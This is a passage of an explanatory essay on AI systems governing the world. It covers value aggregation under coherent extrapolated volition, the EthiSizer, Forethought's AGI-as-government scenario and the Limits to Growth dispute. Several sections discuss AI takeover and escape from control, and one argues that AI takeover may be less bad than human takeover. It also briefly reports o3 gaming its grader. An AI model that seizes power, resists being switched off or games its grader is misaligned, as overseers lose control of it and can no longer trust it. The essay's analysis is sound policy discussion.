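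The goals would therefore come from everyone alive, after the AI had idealised them. Yudkowsky answers the charge of hidden values more directly than most designers do. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes, and he accepts that the programmers' starting definition could greatly affect the result. In his defence, he imagines al-Qaeda members who are building such a machine and sincerely fear making a mistake. Anyone outside the group would advise them to consult everybody rather than build in their own values, and Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice.

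The thought experiment is a good argument for modesty, but there are many ways to consult everybody. The risk researcher Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions that designers cannot avoid:

- standing, or whose values count
- measurement, or how the AI finds out what those values are
- aggregation, or how it combines them.

Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs a list of people and a way to count their answers before it can consult anyone. Similarly, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. A designer who leaves out either group has made a large moral choice before the AI starts work. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine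 Ethics and AI Alignment* that researchers who try to align AI with many people's values often make the third decision without stating it.

#### Whose wishes, and how much they count

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives reasons for counting all living humans and nobody else. Living people can protest or withdraw their support, and "all living humans" is a simple boundary that rivals might agree on. The group includes young children and isolated tribes because ignoring powerless people would be unfair. Animals and the dead would count only to the extent that living people turned out to care about them.

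One reader replied that other people would defend other rules, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived. The reader also called equal weights an odd way to prevent a fight, since they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The second objection counts against Arbital's argument, which is partly about avoiding conflict, but not against the view that equal weights are fair in themselves.

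Some ways of combining wishes are also dangerous. Suppose the AI imagines people bargaining, and a random person becomes dictator if they cannot agree. Suppose also that 99% of people would then create a world worth +1 to everyone else, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. For the majority, the expected value of failing to agree is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would do better to accept a deal worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for not doing harm. In 2023 Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agreed that it ruled out the method. He wrote that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the system.

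People could also bias an AI that follows society's values by changing those values, as Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. Yudkowsky's scheme has some protection, because propaganda should have less effect on people who know more, but it would do little against a government that had killed its opponents or prevented their births.

#### Who can stop it

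Yudkowsky admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected to get some of them wrong and thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He suggested instead that a tolerant person, the Last Judge, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital also proposes approving or rejecting the result according to the wishes of the project's contributors, idealised in the same way and weighted by contribution. Either check could prevent a horrific outcome, but the contributors are the operators, so the second check would use the operators' values to define "horrific".

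Estlund's objection remains even if the prediction is perfect, because predicting someone's consent is not the same as getting it. Yudkowsky accepts this for dealings between humans. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helper should stop. He thinks different rules apply to a superintelligent machine, partly because humans are unreliable at predicting each other and too fond of interfering. He also denies that his machine would have any moral authority, and describes its work as emergency first aid until people are wise enough to vote directly. The machine would therefore be a temporary guardian, but it would decide for itself when people had become wise enough.

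Arbital says the idea is much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It recommends first building a system for a limited task, then returning to humanity's wishes once the immediate danger has passed.

### The EthiSizer

In *The 6E Essay*, Velikovsky of Newcastle (2023) proposes that people make and play games, phone apps and simulations in which an imaginary AI governs the world, so that everyone can find the flaws in such a ruler before a real one arrives. This is milder than the essay's talk of a "Global Governor" suggests. The simulation would model every country and ecosystem and give each person an ethics score. When someone faced a big decision, it would list the options with their scores and leave the choice to the person.

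The players and the people who make the games would supply the values, and the essay calls for as many rival versions as possible. This answers the charge of concealment better than the Venus Project does, because comparing versions would show where their makers disagree. But it provides no way to choose between the versions, and people who enjoy such games are a narrow sample of humanity.

The essay makes less careful claims about what the finished system could do. It says the EthiSizer would know the consequences of actions, which people can only guess at, and would protect the public from unethical groups, including some political movements. A machine that may label a political movement unethical needs a theory of politics, which its makers or players would have to provide. Scores that began as advice could also end up being used to decide whose life matters more. The essay quotes a puzzle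 of this kind that GPT-4 wrote for *Wired*, in which a runaway trolley will kill either five people with low ethics scores or one person with a high score.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build it might become a government by accident. Its builders would have to decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice would be the project's governing board. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals before anyone could respond. Other people would then have only as much power as the board chose to give them.

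Forethought treats this as one possibility among several. Competitors might soon catch up, or the AI might escape everyone's control. The note presents its conclusions as weakly held, and as features that the scenario makes more desirable, not as an overall recommendation. They are that:

- governments should lead the project, because companies have no experience of governing political power and a chief executive might become a dictator
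- a coalition of democracies should run it, so that if one member turns authoritarian the others can resist
- the arrangement should expire after a set time, when the members would negotiate a new one with AI's help
- countries outside the coalition should receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

Each member would hold a fixed share of the votes, roughly reflecting its size. The shares would be fixed so that a country could not seize control by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. But suppose two members start with 100 million people and half the votes each, and one grows to 900 million. A citizen of the smaller member would then have nine times as much voting power as a citizen of the larger one. Forethought acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it.

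The board would set the goals, and the note does not claim they would be neutral, so the charge of concealment does not apply, at least to the design. The harder question concerns people outside the coalition. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

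These are reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to govern better than a dictator, and perhaps better than a world parliament, but they don't give the coalition a right to rule everyone else. The orders of magnitude measure how many viewpoints a government might draw on, but a Nigerian governed by a foreign board has no vote, no matter how many Americans have one.

Many technology leaders, including some who might run such a project, admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent "Minds" run a society of great abundance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of life after AGI. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) documents this admiration and argues that the novels can make a world without politics seem normal and give very powerful people a flattering vocabulary. However,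 liking a novel is weak evidence of a plan to build the society it describes, and many readers find the books more ambivalent about the Minds than these admirers do.

### A machine or a human usurper

A person might use AI to seize the world, or an AI might seize it for itself. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward honesty and kindness in AI. People who seize power also tend to be unusually ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI clever enough to take over would probably also make fewer disastrous mistakes.

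Davidson also gives the main objections. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important way, so the pleasant manner of today's models is a poor guide to its values. Developers also increasingly train models on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than being kind. An AI trained that way might use the future for something almost worthless to people. Davidson replies that developers could succeed in teaching an AI good values and still fail to teach it not to take power.

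Others disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several researchers had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average than an AI takeover. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives their caution some support, because an AI's skill in taking power would not show that its goals were good. So does the finding that OpenAI's o3 often did what it expected its grader to reward rather than what it had learned OpenAI's leadership wanted.

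The comparison is also narrower than it sounds. If "well-aligned" means that an AI obeys its owner, a dictator could own it, and rule by the AI would then be rule by the dictator. If it means that the AI has good values, those values would presumably include a reluctance to rule people without their consent. Davidson may well be right that a kind AI would rule better than a cruel person, but this is a reason to guard against human coups rather than to put an AI in charge.

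### The *Limits to Growth* dispute

Any of these systems would have to forecast how the whole world responds to its decisions. World3, a 1970s model that attempted such a forecast, showed how much the results depend on the modelers' assumptions. Velikovsky names it as a forerunner of the EthiSizer.

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders, had commissioned the study. Its computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, resources became scarce and industry had to spend more and more on extracting them. Industrial output then fell, followed by food and population, all before 2100. When the team doubled the resources assumed in the model, growth lasted longer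 and pollution caused the collapse instead.

Researchers at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 with a book published in America as *Models of Doom*. They reran the model and found that its results depended heavily on a few pessimistic assumptions. In World3, population and industry could grow exponentially, but technology could improve only within limits. Adding steady improvements of a percent or two a year in resource supply and pollution control postponed the collapse indefinitely.

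A calculation much cruder than World3 shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year. With continuous growth, it lasts

T = ln(1 + 250g) / g years.

If the economy grows by 3% a year without using the resource more efficiently, the resource runs out in about 71 years. If efficiency improves by 2% a year, use grows by only 1% and the resource lasts about 125 years. If efficiency improves by 4%, use shrinks by 1% a year and the resource never runs out. Nobody in 1972 could observe the efficiency gains of the next century, so anyone making a forecast had to guess the rate.

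The Sussex group also objected that World3, because it used world averages, could not show a rich country using a resource that a poor one needed. Christopher Freeman, an economist in the group, made a charge close to values laundering when he complained of "computer fetishism", the habit of giving a model more authority than its human assumptions deserve.

The modellers had never offered the runs as exact predictions. They replied that their critics applied small-scale reasoning to a large-scale problem, had produced no rival model of how growth and resources interact, and had not specified the technical and social changes they expected to solve the problem. They also traced part of the dispute to different ideas of humanity. In their view, the critics believed people could master nature, while the modellers saw people as one species within it.

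The reply is fair in that faith in technology is also an assumption. The dispute was partly about inductive risk, since a false alarm could keep poor countries poor and false reassurance could ruin the planet. More data have not settled the dispute. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that three decades of figures had followed the standard run quite closely, but the collapse in that run comes after those decades.

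A group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina thought that the main obstacles to a decent life for everyone were political and that *The Limits to Growth* treated the existing division of wealth as given. In 1976 they published their own model, which directed resources towards basic needs to raise life expectancy, and they stated openly that this was a moral choice.

Outsiders could have this argument because World3 was small enough to publish, read and rerun. A large neural network would be much harder to challenge this way, although critics could use AI to build rival models.

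### Sharing a carbon cap

Better forecasts would not remove the need to choose between values. Suppose the world consists of two blocs that each emit 10 billion tonnes (10 Gt) of carbon dioxide a year. Bloc A has 1 billion people and bloc B has 4 billion. They agree, or a machine correctly calculates, that total emissions must fall to 10 Gt a year.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 10 Gt (10 tonnes per person) | 10 Gt (2.5 tonnes per person) |
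| Equal shares per head | 2 Gt (2 tonnes per person) | 8 Gt (2 tonnes per person) |
| Shares by current emissions | 5 Gt (5 tonnes per person) | 5 Gt (1.25 tonnes per person) |

Equal shares treat the atmosphere as common property and require bloc A to cut its emissions by 80% and bloc B by 20%. Shares based on current emissions require both blocs to cut by 50%. This respects the lives and investments people have built around their present emissions, but it leaves each person in bloc A with four times the allowance of a person in bloc B. Both rules meet the cap exactly, and the populations, emissions and climate are the same under each, so data can't determine which one to choose.

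If the blocs can trade allowances, an AI could find the cheapest cuts wherever they are, and the world would reach the cap at the lowest cost under either rule. But the rule would still determine who pays. At $50 a tonne, the 3 Gt difference between the two rules is worth $150 billion a year to whichever bloc receives it.

A compromise also needs a value judgement. Since the 1990s, campaigners at the Global Commons Institute in London have proposed starting from current shares and moving gradually to equal ones. If bloc A's allowance falls in a straight line from 5 Gt to 2 Gt over 20 years and then stays there, it receives 110 Gt over 40 years. If the fall takes the full 40 years, it receives 140 Gt. Choosing the later date therefore moves 30 Gt from the other bloc to bloc A, as much as the whole world may emit in three years.

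Voting moves the problem to the choice of voting rule. Equal shares win by four to one if every person has a vote and people vote for their own bloc's interest, but no option wins if each bloc has one vote. Forethought's weighted votes could produce either result, depending on the weights.

### What changes at world scale

Cities and countries face the same kinds of choice, but the problems are worse when one system decides for everybody. People disagree more deeply about morality, share no electorate, and cannot leave, and some mistakes may be permanent.

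The largest survey of moral disagreement about machines is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Players decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, and the game collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, players preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied by country. The 130 countries with enough players fell into three broad groups, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included many East Asian countries.

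The survey does not establish what humanity wants, because its players were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, and they had to choose who would die. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people say that a car should treat the lives equally, most chose that answer. A popular preference also need not settle the matter. Players favoured saving the young, but a German government ethics commission had already said that cars must never choose victims by age. A world AI would have to decide which to follow, and disagreements over carbon caps and wars are more complicated than those over a car with failed brakes.

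People inside a country can at least settle such a dispute by a procedure most of them accept. There is no world electorate, and creating one would require deciding whether to give votes to people or to states. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote.

It is harder to judge whether people should be able to leave. Somebody who dislikes a city's welfare system may be able to move, and a government can leave a treaty. Even in Banks's novels, part of the Culture breaks away because it opposes a war. Nobody could leave a system that governed the whole planet. But exit also causes some of the failures that make a world ruler attractive. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and each departure made it easier for others to do less. A system that could prevent such departures could also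 stop people who had good reasons to leave.

Mistakes spread further too. Suppose there are 200 countries and any policymaker has a 5% chance of adopting a disastrous policy. If the countries decide separately, an average of 10 will suffer, and the others can see the damage and help. If one system decides for all of them, the average is still 10, but there is a 95% chance that none suffer and a 5% chance that all do. If all do, no country is left to show that another policy would have worked. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than governments would improve these odds, but there would still be no other country's policy to compare with its own, and the machine might also prevent anyone from correcting it.

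If the law treated such a system as a person, its operators could also blame it for their own mistakes. Stronger international institutions would leave people responsible, and the ozone treaty shows that governments can achieve a great deal once they agree on a goal and a way to enforce it. The carbon example is less encouraging, because two blocs could agree that fairness matters and still want different shares.

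### What the world could still delegate

The critique of neutrality rules out less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It rules out the Venus Project's claim that a machine could govern without anyone choosing its values, and it rules out giving an AI the carbon cap and calling its division of emissions scientific. It does not by itself rule out a system whose designers publish their value judgements, as Yudkowsky largely did. Objections to that kind of system have to be that people have not consented to it, that they cannot leave it, and that its errors could be permanent. Together, these objections count heavily against giving any AI final authority over the world's goals, over who may live or go free, or over whether people can switch it off.

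An AI could still measure each country's emissions from satellite images, detect cheating, find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, and show every government what each rule would cost its people. Governments could even let it apply a formula they had agreed on, if they published the formula and an independent court could hear complaints. The value judgement would then be in the treaty, where people could find and dispute it. Countries that distrusted one supplier could run their own systems on the same data and compare the results.

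The dangers that worry Bostrom and his co-authors are a harder case. If anyone could cheaply build a weapon that might kill everybody, waiting for a committee could be fatal, and almost everyone would agree that the weapon should be stopped. A system that watched for that one weapon and could halt its construction would impose few contested values. But somebody would have to define the weapon, and an operator who could widen the definition could use the same surveillance against political opponents. Several rival states would therefore need to control the definition jointly, and the system's authority would have to lapse unless they renewed it.
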